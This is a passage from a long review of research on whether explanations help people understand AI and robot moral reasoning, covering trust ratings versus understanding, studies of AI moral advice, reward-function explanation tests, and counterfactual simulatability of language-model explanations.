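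The integrity rating has a similar problem because its definition covers both whether the robot has stable principles and whether the rater finds them acceptable. Someone who gives a low rating may think the robot has no stable principles and need a better explanation, or she may already understand its principles and object to them.

The preprint on justifications compares a justification with a mere explanation, while Kox and colleagues compare admitting a choice with admitting an error, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Speed on a military mission is also less obviously a moral value than sparing someone pain, and the choice in Kox and colleagues' experiment put the participants themselves at risk. But perceived ability recovered after the choice explanation, which fits the preprint's suggestion that people can object to a robot's decision and still think the robot competent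 to make decisions.

### Agreeing with the reasons or the decision

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated users' views of an AI advisor's decision from their views of its reasons, since a user can like one and reject the other. The researchers gave 121 people from the US and the UK a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three chatbots. Each dilemma set two values against each other, and the researchers treated the option that fitted the value a participant had scored higher on as the decision that person's values favoured.

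One of their examples is a parent who must choose between a promotion and more time with the children. For a participant who puts the people close to her first, the advisors would reply along these lines:

| What matches the participant's values | Recommendation | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision and reason | Keep the family time | Being present is how you care for your children |
| Decision only | Keep the family time | Refusing now leaves you free for a bigger offer later |
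| Reason only | Take the promotion | The extra money is how you will care for them |

When participants chose which advisor they would ask about a dilemma, they picked the one that matched only their reasons 40% of the time and each of the other two about 30% of the time. Someone who already leans towards staying at home may learn more from an advisor that shares her values but recommends the opposite decision than from one that agrees with her on both, especially if its argument for the promotion appeals to her children's welfare. The researchers also inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire and did not use it to predict what she would actually choose, so she may have wanted the promotion all along.

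The pattern changed when participants considered using the same advisors for new tasks, whether to consult them, have them draft a message or let them act on the participant's behalf. The advisor that matched on both counts gained 12.9 percentage points relative to the reason-only advisor, although participants did not consistently prefer any one advisor. They wanted no advisor in 12% of choices about consulting and 38% of choices about letting one act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, so the study measured willingness to rely on an advisor, not actual reliance.

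An attentive participant could have worked out what principles the advisors followed. Over eight dilemmas, the reason-only advisor always argued from the value she had rated higher and always recommended the option associated with the other value. If she noticed this, she could predict its advice on a ninth dilemma and would have a good reason not to let it answer her boss's job offer. The shift towards the advisor that matched on both counts would be expected if some participants noticed. This is only indirect evidence that they did, because the study measured which advisor people preferred, not what they expected it to recommend.

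The study also tested comprehension directly, but with different people. Before the main experiment, 42 annotators made 408 judgments about which decision each reply recommended and which value its reasons appealed to. Park and colleagues required at least 85% of these judgments to match what they had intended. They also required the accuracy of annotators who endorsed a reply's value to be within five percentage points of the accuracy of those who didn't.

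The last requirement is a good idea for any study of moral explanations, because it tests whether readers can recognise a value they don't share. But recognising a value in a reply is easier than predicting how an advisor will weigh it against others in a new case.

### Following advice

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, asked why people change their moral judgments after getting advice from a language model. They distinguish deferring to an advisor, which means believing something because the advisor said so, from judging the advisor's reasons for oneself. People can do both at once. For example, a friend may persuade you not to buy an expensive mountain bike partly because you trust her and partly because she reminds you that your commute is five flat, paved miles.

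Their three studies used everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others:

| What the researchers varied | What they found |
| --- | --- |
| Whether they attributed AI-written advice to a language model or a human philosopher | Participants trusted human advisors more, but both were equally persuasive |
| Whether the language model had earlier given sensible advice or inappropriate, tangential advice | Neither its past performance nor how trustworthy participants thought it was affected its persuasiveness |
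| Whether the advice came with good reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons | Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, and absurd ones may have been less persuasive |

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the model one response at a time, accepting advice that seems good enough. Like Hills, whom they cite, they worry that people who only defer do not develop their own moral understanding.

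The results with good reasons and no reasons may also reflect people's ability to supply the reason themselves. If a chatbot recommends picking up a stranger's litter in a park, most people can work out why. A bare recommendation might prompt them to think of the reason, so a written one would add little even if they weren't deferring to the chatbot. People would find it harder to supply the reason if the dilemma were less familiar or the advisor's principles differed from their own.

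Whichever interpretation is right, a change in someone's moral judgment is poor evidence that she has understood the machine's reasoning, because the same change occurs when the machine gives no reasoning. Landes and colleagues measured participants' own judgments about what to do. Like Park and colleagues, they did not set out to test whether participants knew the advisor's principles. The absurd reasons did put people off, which suggests that they read what the model wrote.

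The first two studies also suggest that trust ratings don't reliably show whose advice people will take. Participants rated one kind of advisor as more trustworthy than the other but followed both equally. Trust ratings are an even less direct measure of whether people can predict what an advisor will say.

### When reasons change people's own judgments

Another 2026 experiment found that reasons do add to an AI's influence. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's classic method, in which a participant hears several actors give the same predetermined answer before giving her own. They randomly assigned 165 people to four groups, which answered 18 trolley-style dilemmas. A control group answered without any influence. In the other groups, participants first heard one of the following:

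- six actors in a video call, most of whom answered before the participant
- a synthetic voice that they believed belonged to an AI, which gave only its answer
- the same kind of voice, which also gave one or two sentences of philosophical reasoning

On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the actors or the voice chose an answer that went against the usual moral view. The researchers measured how far participants' answers were from a "predicted" response and treated a shorter distance as more conformity. The average distance was 1.56 with the AI that gave only answers, 1.23 with the AI that also gave reasons and 1.12 with the human majority. The difference between the two AI groups was large (0.80 standard deviations, p = .001).

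The description of this score is confusing, and the direction of the result depends on how one reads it. Venerina and colleagues write that they derived the predicted responses from the control group, but they also designed the scripted answers to oppose what the control group usually said. Their conclusion requires "predicted" to mean the scripted answer. If it meant the control group's answer, a shorter distance would show resistance, and the reasons would have made the AI *less* influential. The first reading is more plausible because it makes the human majority the strongest influence, as one would expect from Asch's method.

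On that reading, reasons helped here, although Landes and colleagues found no benefit. Perhaps a bare answer that contradicts ordinary morality sounds like a malfunction and a philosophical reason makes it respectable, whereas a recommendation to be a little less selfish doesn't need that kind of support. But the subject of the advice can't explain the difference alone. The experiment with ChatGPT's advice on sacrificing one life to save five is closer in subject to this one, yet it agrees with Landes and colleagues, as its title reports that the advice influenced people "with or without justification". Participants in the conformity experiment also answered aloud straight after the voice, and some may have gone along with it without being convinced.

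The reasons could influence participants' judgments without helping them understand an AI system, because there was no system to understand. One sample reason appeals to harm minimisation and recommends the option that "preserves more lives". Another appeals to the principle of double effect, which distinguishes harm a person intends from harm she merely foresees, and makes permissibility depend on "intent rather than outcome". The two principles can easily give opposite verdicts, but an experimenter was playing recordings in a fixed order, with no AI weighing one principle against the other. The scripted answers included deontological ones, but Venerina and colleagues had chosen them to contradict the control group's.

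### Approval and understanding

Approval, a judgment about whether the machine acted well or is fit to use, can occur with or without understanding. Suppose a search robot leads its team down a short but dangerous path and somebody gets hurt. The robot always puts speed ahead of the safety of any one team member. Four people hear about the accident:

| | Approves | Disapproves |
| --- | --- | --- |
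| Understands the priority | Expects more such risks and accepts them for the sake of the mission | Expects more such risks and wants a different robot |
| Does not understand it | Thinks the robot took an exceptional risk that it wouldn't normally take | Thinks the robot's sensors failed |

People who approve will generally trust the robot more than those who disapprove, whether or not they understand it. An explanation can therefore change trust by changing whether people approve, without changing whether they understand the robot.

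In a hypothetical example, three groups of 100 people hear about the accident. The first gets no explanation. The second gets a warm one, in which the robot says it cares about the team and did what it believed was right. The third gets a blunt one, in which the robot says it puts speed ahead of any one person's safety and would do so again. Suppose that people who approve rate their trust at 7 out of 10 and people who disapprove rate it at 3. Also suppose that people who understand the robot's reasoning predict 90% of its later choices correctly, while the others guess and get 50% right.

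| | No explanation | Warm | Blunt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understand and approve | 5 | 5 | 35 |
| Understand and disapprove | 5 | 5 | 55 |
| Do not understand and approve | 45 | 75 | 5 |
| Do not understand and disapprove | 45 | 15 | 5 |
| Average trust | 5.0 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| Correct predictions | 54% | 54% | 86% |

The warm explanation raises trust by 1.2 points but teaches people nothing. The blunt one lowers trust because most of the people who learn the robot's priority dislike it. A researcher who measured only trust would recommend the warm explanation, and the team would then follow the robot down the next dangerous path unaware of the risk.

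Something like the warm explanation can happen in practice. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* warns that an effective attempt at repair can lead people to trust a robot that is no better at its task than before. The blunt explanation has a parallel in research on moral advisors. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four preregistered studies by Myers and Everett, with 2,604 participants. They found that people expect AI moral advisors to be more utilitarian than human ones and distrust advisors that are utilitarian. So an explanation that clearly conveys a utilitarian principle could easily make people trust a robot less.

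### Why measure trust anyway?

A test of understanding doesn't show how people will act on what they learn. Two people might be equally good at predicting when a care robot will lie, but one might let it look after her mother while the other would send it back. According to research by Xie and colleagues, summarised in *When Robots Say No* (2025), people's decisions to delegate a task to a robot depend on how they judge its ability and intentions, not only on how much they trust it overall. Anyone deciding whether to put a robot in a home or a rescue team needs to know how people will react to it.

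Separate ratings for different kinds of trust are more useful than one overall score. Malle's questionnaire distinguishes trust in a machine's performance (whether it is competent and reliable) from moral trust (whether it is ethical, transparent and benevolent). The closest it has to a measure of understanding is "predictable", one of its words for reliability. But a person who calls a robot predictable is reporting an impression, like the people who rated their own understanding. Blame is also worth measuring, because Malle reports that about 70% of people regard robots and AI as reasonable targets of it.

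People's trust can match reality better than it does in the invented example. Malle also reports that in studies of teaching robots, trust closely followed how well the robot performed and how difficult its task was. But performance is easier to observe than an ethical principle. A person can see a robot drop a cup, but a robot that ranks speed above safety may behave like any other until the two conflict.

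Trust ratings are most informative when the same participants also predict the robot's behavior, because researchers can then compare each person's trust in the robot with how well they predict it. If people distrust the robot and can't predict what it will do, a clearer explanation might help. If they distrust it and predict it well, the designer should reconsider the robot's priorities, because a more persuasive explanation would only make people comfortable with a robot they have good reason to reject.

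## Testing whether people have learned a robot's priorities

A search robot that puts speed ahead of safety is weighing two considerations, and many robots weigh more. Engineers usually write these priorities as a reward function, which scores every outcome, and the robot looks for the plan with the highest total. Because the priorities are numbers, a researcher can compare them with what a participant thinks they are. Roboticists have developed several tests that do this, but have tried them mostly on tasks without moral content.

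### A list of features with weights

The simplest kind of reward function is linear. It consists of a list of features, which are the things the robot takes into account, and a weight for each:

*R* = *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*φ*ₖ

Here *φ*₁ is the amount of the first feature and *w*₁ is how much each unit of it counts. The reward for a plan is the sum over everything that happens in it.

Suppose a rescue robot enters a flooded house. It earns 6 points for getting the resident out alive, 3 for keeping its promise to phone her son, and 1 for carrying her television upstairs. A plan that does all three scores 10, and a plan that skips only the phone call scores 7.

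Someone who knows this list knows what the robot values. She can tell that it would leave the television behind to make the call but would not slow down to be polite, because politeness isn't on the list. She knows a principle rather than a single verdict, since the same list applies to houses she has never heard about. The utilitarian robot in the trolley experiment already works this way. Its features are facts such as whether the five people live, and its weights are the utilities of those facts.

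### Four tests

Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah proposed four tests of whether people know a robot's priorities in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021). They had in mind robots that try to learn what their users want. A user who can see where the robot's priorities differ from her own can correct the robot faster.

| Test | What the participant does | A simple score |
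| --- | --- | --- |
| Free description | Describes in her own words what the robot values and what matters more | Overlap with the robot's list |
| Choosing and weighting features | Picks features from a longer list and weights them | Overlap with the robot's list |
| Preferred course of action | Picks the plan the robot would prefer from several | Reward of her pick ÷ reward of the best option |
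| Best demonstration | Performs the task as the robot ideally would | Reward of her plan ÷ reward of the best plan |

The overlap score compares two sets. *G* contains the robot's features and every pairwise ranking between them, and *H* contains the participant's. The score is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either:

overlap = |*H* ∩ *G*| / |*H* ∪ *G*|

The rescue robot ranks life over promises over property, which makes three features and three rankings (life over promises, life over property, promises over property). A participant who names only life and property and ranks them correctly has two features and one ranking right, so her overlap is 3/6, or 0.5. Adding politeness at the bottom of her list would give her one wrong feature and two wrong rankings and lower her score to 3/9, so listing every value one can think of is not a good strategy.

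The same participant would probably rescue the resident, carry the television upstairs and skip the phone call. Her demonstration is worth 7 and the best one is worth 10, so she scores 0.7. She made the same mistake in both tests, so her higher score in the second doesn't mean she is better at acting on the priorities than at naming them.

Dividing one reward by another also has a technical problem. If every plan gets the resident out, perhaps because she can walk out by herself, then even a robot that does nothing useful earns 6 out of 10. In later work, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, therefore took the worst possible plan into account:

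score = 1 − (*R*(best) − *R*(participant)) / (*R*(best) − *R*(worst))

The numerator is the regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best plan. If the best plan is worth 10 and the worst is worth 0, a demonstration worth 7 scores 0.7. If the worst plan is worth 6, the same demonstration scores only 0.25, because the participant has lost three of the four points at stake.

Researchers also use regret to measure what a robot has learned from a person. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), in which 101 people taught a robot, defines regret as the reward the robot loses by acting on its learned reward function instead of the true one.

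### Which explanations helped

The 2021 paper only proposed an experiment, and Sanneman and Shah's first results came the following year. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared many kinds of explanation for reward functions with few or many features. Stating the reward information directly worked well regardless of the number of features. The next best approach was abstraction, which groups features. For example, the rescue robot could say that it puts people's interests ahead of objects. This is easier to remember than three separate weights, but it leaves out how much the robot values a life compared with a promise.

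Participants put in more mental effort and understood less when there were more features. Full or nearly full information also took more effort, but abstractions reduced the effort when the reward function was complicated.

The success of direct statements is less impressive when the test asks people for the features and weights the robot has already told them, because they can do well by remembering the answer. Memory helps less on tests that ask for a plan, because the explanation doesn't contain the answer. Still, a direct statement seems worth trying for moral principles. The robots in the trolley experiment gave a reason for one verdict and left people to work out the rule, but they could have stated it.

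The 2024 experiments varied the quality of the explanation more systematically. In the first, participants had to cross a five-by-five grid, collecting as much reward as possible from squares worth between −1 and +1 each. The explanation was a heat map that divided the squares into one to eight groups. A map with only one group doesn't show which squares are better, so that condition was close to having no explanation.

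A program generated the maps by balancing complexity and distortion. Complexity is how much information a map preserves about the individual squares. Distortion is the average error in predicting a square's reward from its group, measured as mean squared error. Sanneman and colleagues also made deliberately unhelpful maps, such as ones that grouped squares into vertical strips when the rewards didn't follow columns. These could be just as complex as the good maps but contained much less information about the rewards.

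After each map, participants ranked some squares by importance and then drew the best path. The ranking score was the overlap formula applied only to pairwise rankings, and the path score was the regret formula above. Each participant did this for two grids, one with rewards that fell off smoothly from a single point and one with random rewards. A second experiment used colours instead of squares. Participants received an explanation of how much each colour was worth and were asked to collect coloured samples along a path. After exclusions, each experiment had 45 participants.

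The table shows the correlation between an explanation's distortion and people's scores. A value of −1 would mean that scores were lower with every increase in distortion.

| Task | Ranking score | Path score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid with smooth rewards | −.97 | −.63 |
| Grid with random rewards | −.83 | −.68 |
| Colours, smooth rewards | −.47 | Not significant |
| Colours, rewards with jumps | −.40 | Not significant |

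Better explanations led to better rankings in all four cases, but to better paths only on the grids. Sanneman and colleagues suggest two reasons why paths did not improve with colours. Some people found the best path by guessing, even after an uninformative explanation. The heat map also showed a chart of colours rather than the grid that participants had to cross, so they needed an extra step to turn what they had learned into a path.

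These correlations are more trustworthy than the scores themselves. On the grids, a straight line fitted to the data puts the path score for an undistorted explanation at about 1, the maximum, but the ranking score at only 0.35. This can't mean that people understood the paths three times as well as the priorities. The ranking score is low partly because the overlap formula counts a reversed pair twice, once as a ranking the participant missed and once as a ranking she made up. A participant who orders every pair and gets half of them right therefore scores a third. Guessing should also score about a third, but the fitted line falls to 0.17 at a distortion of 0.2, perhaps because many people's rankings contained ties.

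### Do the tests measure the same thing?

*Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (Sanneman and Shah, 2023) examined whether scores on these tests measure one ability or several. It used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying qualities that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) reports that the analysis found two such qualities: feature alignment, which is how similar a person's features and weights are to the robot's, and policy alignment, which is how similar their choices of action are.

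This is roughly the difference between being able to state the robot's priorities and being able to work out what it will do. Hills made a similar distinction for moral understanding when she listed giving a reason and drawing a conclusion from it as separate abilities.

The tests of action were weaker indicators of the explanations' quality than the tests of features. Sanneman and colleagues think this is probably because the tests of action also require participants to turn priorities into a plan. A participant may know exactly what each square is worth and still miss the best path because she is bad at mazes. Planning ability therefore adds noise to the score, and a researcher who used only the demonstration test might blame the explanation for a low score caused by poor planning.

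A features test can also overstate understanding, because someone who has memorised the ranking but can't apply it would do well. For most purposes, such as deciding whether to leave the robot alone with a family member, being able to apply the ranking matters more. A study with room for only one of the two tests should probably choose the one closest to what its participants would later have to do.

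### Explaining what the robot has not learned

If people can tell how a robot's priorities differ from their own, they should be able to eliminate the difference. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, using a robot arm learning to carry a mug across a table.

People taught the arm by guiding it by hand. They had to keep the mug upright, low over the table, and away from a laptop and people, and it is hard to attend to all four requirements at once. If a teacher moves the arm close to the laptop sometimes and far from it at other times, the robot can't infer whether she doesn't care about the distance or just wasn't thinking about it.

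The method of Merker and colleagues has four steps:

1. The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. A feature that the teacher was controlling should vary little.
2. It picks out the features that vary so much that she was probably not attending to them.
3. It names them and asks for more demonstrations, for example by saying that it is uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop.
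4. It relearns the weights, relying on each set of demonstrations mainly for the features the teacher was presumably attending to.

In the user study, 12 participants each completed three conditions in varying order. In one, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In another, it first performed the movement as it had learned it. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about, and the researchers made sure it always named the right one. To measure how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward function, the researchers used the true reward of the movements that function would select.

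| Condition | Change in reward |
| --- | --- |
| Request only | −0.018 |
| Robot shows what it has learned | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 |

The difference between the conditions is statistically significant (F(2, 22) = 14.94, p < .001), but the improvement of 0.021 is only about 2% of the scale, which runs from the worst available movements to the best. Participants did not find the task less demanding with an explanation. Five preferred the explanation, five watching the robot, and two the plain request.

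Most of the improvement also seems to come from step 4. When Merker and colleagues left out the special weighting, the explanation condition did no better than the others (−0.017). When they applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Merker and colleagues reply that unless the robot has asked a person to attend to the laptop, it isn't entitled to assume that she did. This is a fair defence of the method as a whole, since the explanation makes the assumption reasonable. But the results are stronger evidence that the explanation helped the robot interpret the demonstrations than that it helped people give better ones.

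The study did not test whether participants knew the robot's priorities, because they heard all four objectives in advance and the explanation covered only where the robot was unsure. The most relevant result for understanding is which feature participants said they had emphasised in their demonstrations. Nearly everyone named the feature in question after an explanation, but they often named the wrong one after watching the robot move. A single movement didn't reliably show people which of the four considerations was missing.

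Naming the feature also left some confusion. Some participants took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and others as a request to stay as far away as possible, so their demonstrations conflicted. In the task about people, the standard deviation of the named feature was 0.099 with the explanation and 0.022 with the plain request.

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu had a robot learn from people's choices instead of their demonstrations. The robot showed a person two possible movements, noted which features to focus on, and asked which movement was better. In a user study, these notes significantly improved what the robot learned. Changing the robot's starting assumptions so that it asked about features it was unsure of also significantly improved its learning, and each change made the other more effective. Like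 the earlier study, this one measured how well the robot learned the person's priorities and didn't test whether the person understood the robot's.

### From mugs to morals

Crossing a grid raises no ethical question, and keeping a mug away from people involves only a little concern for safety. Researchers could fairly easily use the same tests for ethical decisions, though. They could explain the rescue robot's decision in one house, ask participants to list and rank what the robot values, and then have them choose its plan for another house. All four scores would work unchanged for a robot that actually adds up weighted values.

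A good score on the ranking test would not show that a participant knows how much more the robot values one priority than another. The weights 6, 3 and 1 put life first, but a robot with these weights would still abandon the resident to keep three promises, because three promises are worth 9 points. With weights of 60, 3 and 1, it would take 21 promises. Both robots have the same ranking, so a participant could get an overlap of 6/6 for either of them without knowing which one would let the woman drown to keep three promises.

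But different weights often lead to the same choices. Doubling all three weights, for example, changes none of the robot's choices. In any house with one resident, one promise and one television, the robots with weights of 6 and 60 for life always make the same choice. A participant who got the weights wrong could predict every choice correctly, and marking her down would make sense only if the robot might later meet a case where the difference matters. Researchers who want to know whether people can tell the two robots apart have to include a case where the robots choose differently.

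Some moral rules are absolute bans rather than weights, such as act-deontology's ban on inherently bad acts and the shopping robot's rule against stealing. A very large weight can have the same effect as a ban if the amounts weighed against it are limited. If the robot can never have more than 20 promises to keep, a weight of 100 for life will always outweigh them. Without a limit, enough promises would outweigh any finite weight.

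The regret score also handles prohibitions badly, because it gives partial credit for being close to the best plan. Suppose the rescue robot is not allowed to lie. A participant demonstrates a plan in which the robot gets a stubborn resident to leave by falsely telling her that her son is waiting outside, then phones him and saves the television. If the score counts only the three weighted features, this plan earns 10 out of 10, though the robot would never carry it out. Deducting 2 points for the lie would give a score of 0.8, which is still misleading because understanding a prohibition is not a matter of degree. It would be more accurate to check separately whether the plan breaks the rule, and to compute regret only among plans that don't.

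People may also name a robot's values correctly and still mispredict what it will do, because they interpret those values differently from its designer. Everyone can see which squares on a grid are dark, but it is less obvious whether keeping quiet about a son's accident is dishonest. A participant who correctly says that the robot ranks honesty above kindness could expect it to tell the resident everything, even though its designer labelled only false statements as lies. The two readings of "distance to the laptop" caused a similar problem, even with an object that participants could see and measure.

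Finally, participants could match the rescue robot's list perfectly just by projecting their own priorities onto it, because most people already rank life over promises over property. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) dealt with this problem by disguising the features. Participants learned how a taxi robot moves around a grid and then predicted its actions in new grids. The robot avoided mud and sought out recharging stations, but participants saw only yellow squares and green hexagons, so they couldn't rely on what they knew about mud.

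Disguising moral features in the same way would show whether people can learn unfamiliar priorities, but participants would no longer have to decide whether an act counts as a lie or a broken promise. A study could keep that decision by instead giving the robot unusual priorities, such as ranking property above promises. Participants who relied only on their own values would then get the ranking wrong.

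## Predicting a language model's answers from its own explanations

The answer key for the rescue robot is easy to write because its designer chose the weights. A language model's moral judgments come from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and even its developers can't work out a principle from them. The model can state a principle when asked, but that principle may not be what produced the judgment. To find out whether the explanation helped people, an experimenter therefore has to ask the model new questions and use its actual answers as the key.

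Counterfactual simulatability tests whether a person can use a language model's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to altered versions of the question. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example. A user asks a language model whether dolphins swim, and it answers yes, explaining that all aquatic animals swim. The user would then expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has given her a wrong mental model, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

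### How the test works

1. The researcher asks the model a question and records its answer and explanation.
2. She alters the question.
3. Some participants read the original question and answer, but no explanation, and predict the model's answer to the altered question.
4. Others make the same prediction after also reading the explanation.
5. The researcher puts the altered question to the model and marks every prediction against its answer.
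6. She subtracts the accuracy without the explanation from the accuracy with it.

Suppose two groups predict a model's verdicts on 100 altered dilemmas. The group without explanations gets 60% right and the group with explanations gets 72%, a gain of 12 percentage points. The trolley-and-bridge experiment had no group without explanations, and without one a researcher might credit the explanations with all 72%. A gain of 12 points can also hide errors that the explanations caused, since they might have corrected 20 predictions and made 8 correct ones wrong.

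Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In the example, the normalized gain is 0.12 / 0.40, or 30%, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. If accuracy had fallen from 60% to 52%, the normalized gain would be −20%, and participants would have predicted more accurately without the explanations.

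The altered question needs to differ enough from the original that people can't just repeat the first answer, but not so much that they need knowledge the explanation doesn't contain. Mayne and colleagues cite a case in which a model's explanation compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to show that the hummingbird is heavier, and the altered question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, a reader has to know what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill. Moral questions can easily have this problem too, as when a reader knows that a model classifies lying as wrong but not which statements it classifies as lies.

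### An experiment with 28 people

Most recent studies use language models as participants, but Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 human volunteers. All were students, and 18 described themselves as very familiar with language models. They predicted answers by GPT-4, which the instructions called a robot. The questions came from StrategyQA, a collection of yes/no questions that require factual rather than moral reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

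Hong and Roth chose 50 starter questions and altered each in seven ways. Three language models each wrote one new version. The other four versions followed set recipes:

- Changed assumption: whether the king of France visited Berlin becomes whether a president would visit, if France had one instead of a king.
- Changed word: whether a cheetah could outrun a car becomes whether it could outrun a sports car.
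- Changed quantity: whether all birds fly becomes whether some birds fly.
- Added context: whether an animal is a good pet becomes whether it is a good pet given that it is a large wild tiger.

In the first phase, participants saw the starter question, GPT-4's answer and the altered question. They predicted whether GPT-4 would answer yes or no to the altered question, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and wrote a short reason. In the second phase, they also saw an explanation. Some explanations were chains of thought, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers, and others were post-hoc, in which the model answers first and then justifies its answer.

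| Altered question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changed assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Added context | 76% | 82% |
| Changed word | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantity | 82% | 84% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Hong and Roth describe the improvement as modest and uneven, which may overstate it. Even if each overall figure rests on 700 independent predictions, the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so a gain of 2 points could easily be chance. Participants nevertheless became much more confident in their predictions over the same two phases, with average confidence rising from 3.21 to 4.38.

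The explanations may not have caused even the small gain. Everyone answered the questions first without explanations and then again with them, so some of the improvement could come from having a second try. One line of the instructions also described the explanation as the robot's reasoning for the follow-up question, when it was about the starter question. A participant who took this literally could have read the explanation's last words, "So the answer is no", as the answer they were supposed to predict.

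Participants' accuracy on the changed assumptions was below the 50% expected by chance, perhaps because they expected the new condition to reverse the answer more often than it did. One starter question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no, because Oscars have the wrong shape and weight, serve a different purpose and would probably get damaged. The altered question supposed that the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. This removes one reason and leaves the others, but the explanation doesn't show which of them mattered. A reader would have the same problem with a moral explanation that lists everything in favour of a verdict. Lindner and Möllney's necessary reasons avoid this problem, because removing any one of them would reverse the verdict.

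Participants' written reasons suggest that an explanation tends to help when it states a criterion that the altered question mentions directly. But some participants predicted correctly in the first phase and then switched to a wrong answer because of a plausible detail. In Hong and Roth's example, a participant reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, "police officers will be judged dangerous".

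### Rationales and highlighted evidence

Feature attribution is an alternative to a model's own explanation of its answer. A researcher changes parts of the input, observes how the answer changes, and tells the reader which parts had the most influence. Hong and Roth compared the two approaches in a second paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). Language models, mainly GPT-5 mini, made the predictions.

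The task was reading comprehension, again without moral content. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages or indicated that the passage didn't contain the answer. The altered question was another question about the same passage, and there were 1,204 pairs of original and altered questions. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to GPT-5 mini's share of exactly correct predictions.

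| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Post-hoc justification | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The fluent rewriting did much worse than a stiff template that began "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". Readers of the shopping robot's transcripts rated fluent text far higher than clumsy text, so a study that relied on self-ratings might well rank the fluent rewriting above the template.

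Most of the large gain from Llama's chains of thought had little to do with how Llama in particular reaches its answers. When Hong and Roth gave the predictor Llama's reasoning and asked it to predict the *other* two models, accuracy still rose by 18.2 points on average, about three quarters of the 24.0-point gain for Llama itself. In one case, the question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. That fact would help anyone predict how any competent reader would answer. A moral explanation could likewise help participants by supplying a fact they had missed, such as that the side track is empty, without revealing anything about the model's principles.

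It is also unclear whether chains of thought are generally better. In the January study, language models that made the predictions gained about as much from post-hoc explanations as from chains of thought. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen 3 models wrote for users were more useful than their chains of thought, which were about five times as long. The June result may hold only for passages, where step-by-step reasoning tends to repeat the relevant evidence.

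### Replacing the participants with language models

Language models used as study participants can answer thousands of questions overnight, and researchers don't have to pay them or include attention checks. But they may not respond to explanations as people do.

In the January study, the stronger of two model judges, GPT-4.1, gained about 15 points from explanations, while people gained 2. Much of this difference comes from the scoring. The judges could decline to predict, and Hong and Roth counted this as an error, whereas people always had to choose. For GPT-4's chains of thought and the altered questions that GPT-4 had written, the judge's results were:

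| | Without explanation | With explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions it answered | 77% | 92% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 66% | 81% |
| Correct, out of those it answered | 86% | 88% |

The explanations mainly made the judge more willing to answer. This looks similar to the human participants' jump in confidence, but here it counted as a gain in accuracy. On questions both answered, human and model predictions matched only about 60% of the time, which is low for yes/no questions.

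*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) provides the most direct evidence against simulated participants. Language models predicted how smaller programs had classified texts, such as whether a film review was positive or which profession a biography described. These tasks didn't involve moral judgments either. In one condition, the language models received only a description of the task and the names of the categories, with no explanations or examples of the program's behaviour, yet they scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

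A simulator that always gave the correct label would score only 0.5, because the program had misclassified half of the test items. To reach 0.7, the simulator must have given the same wrong label as the program on at least 40% of those misclassified items.

Adding explanations changed the predictions only slightly. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated the dentist category with teeth and dental degrees, while another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against it. The average score was 0.712 with either method. Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators mostly solved the classification task themselves, but say their results don't prove the explanations went unused. Telling the simulators to imitate the program generally made their scores worse. The explanations helped most where the categories were hard to tell apart, such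 as anger and annoyance.

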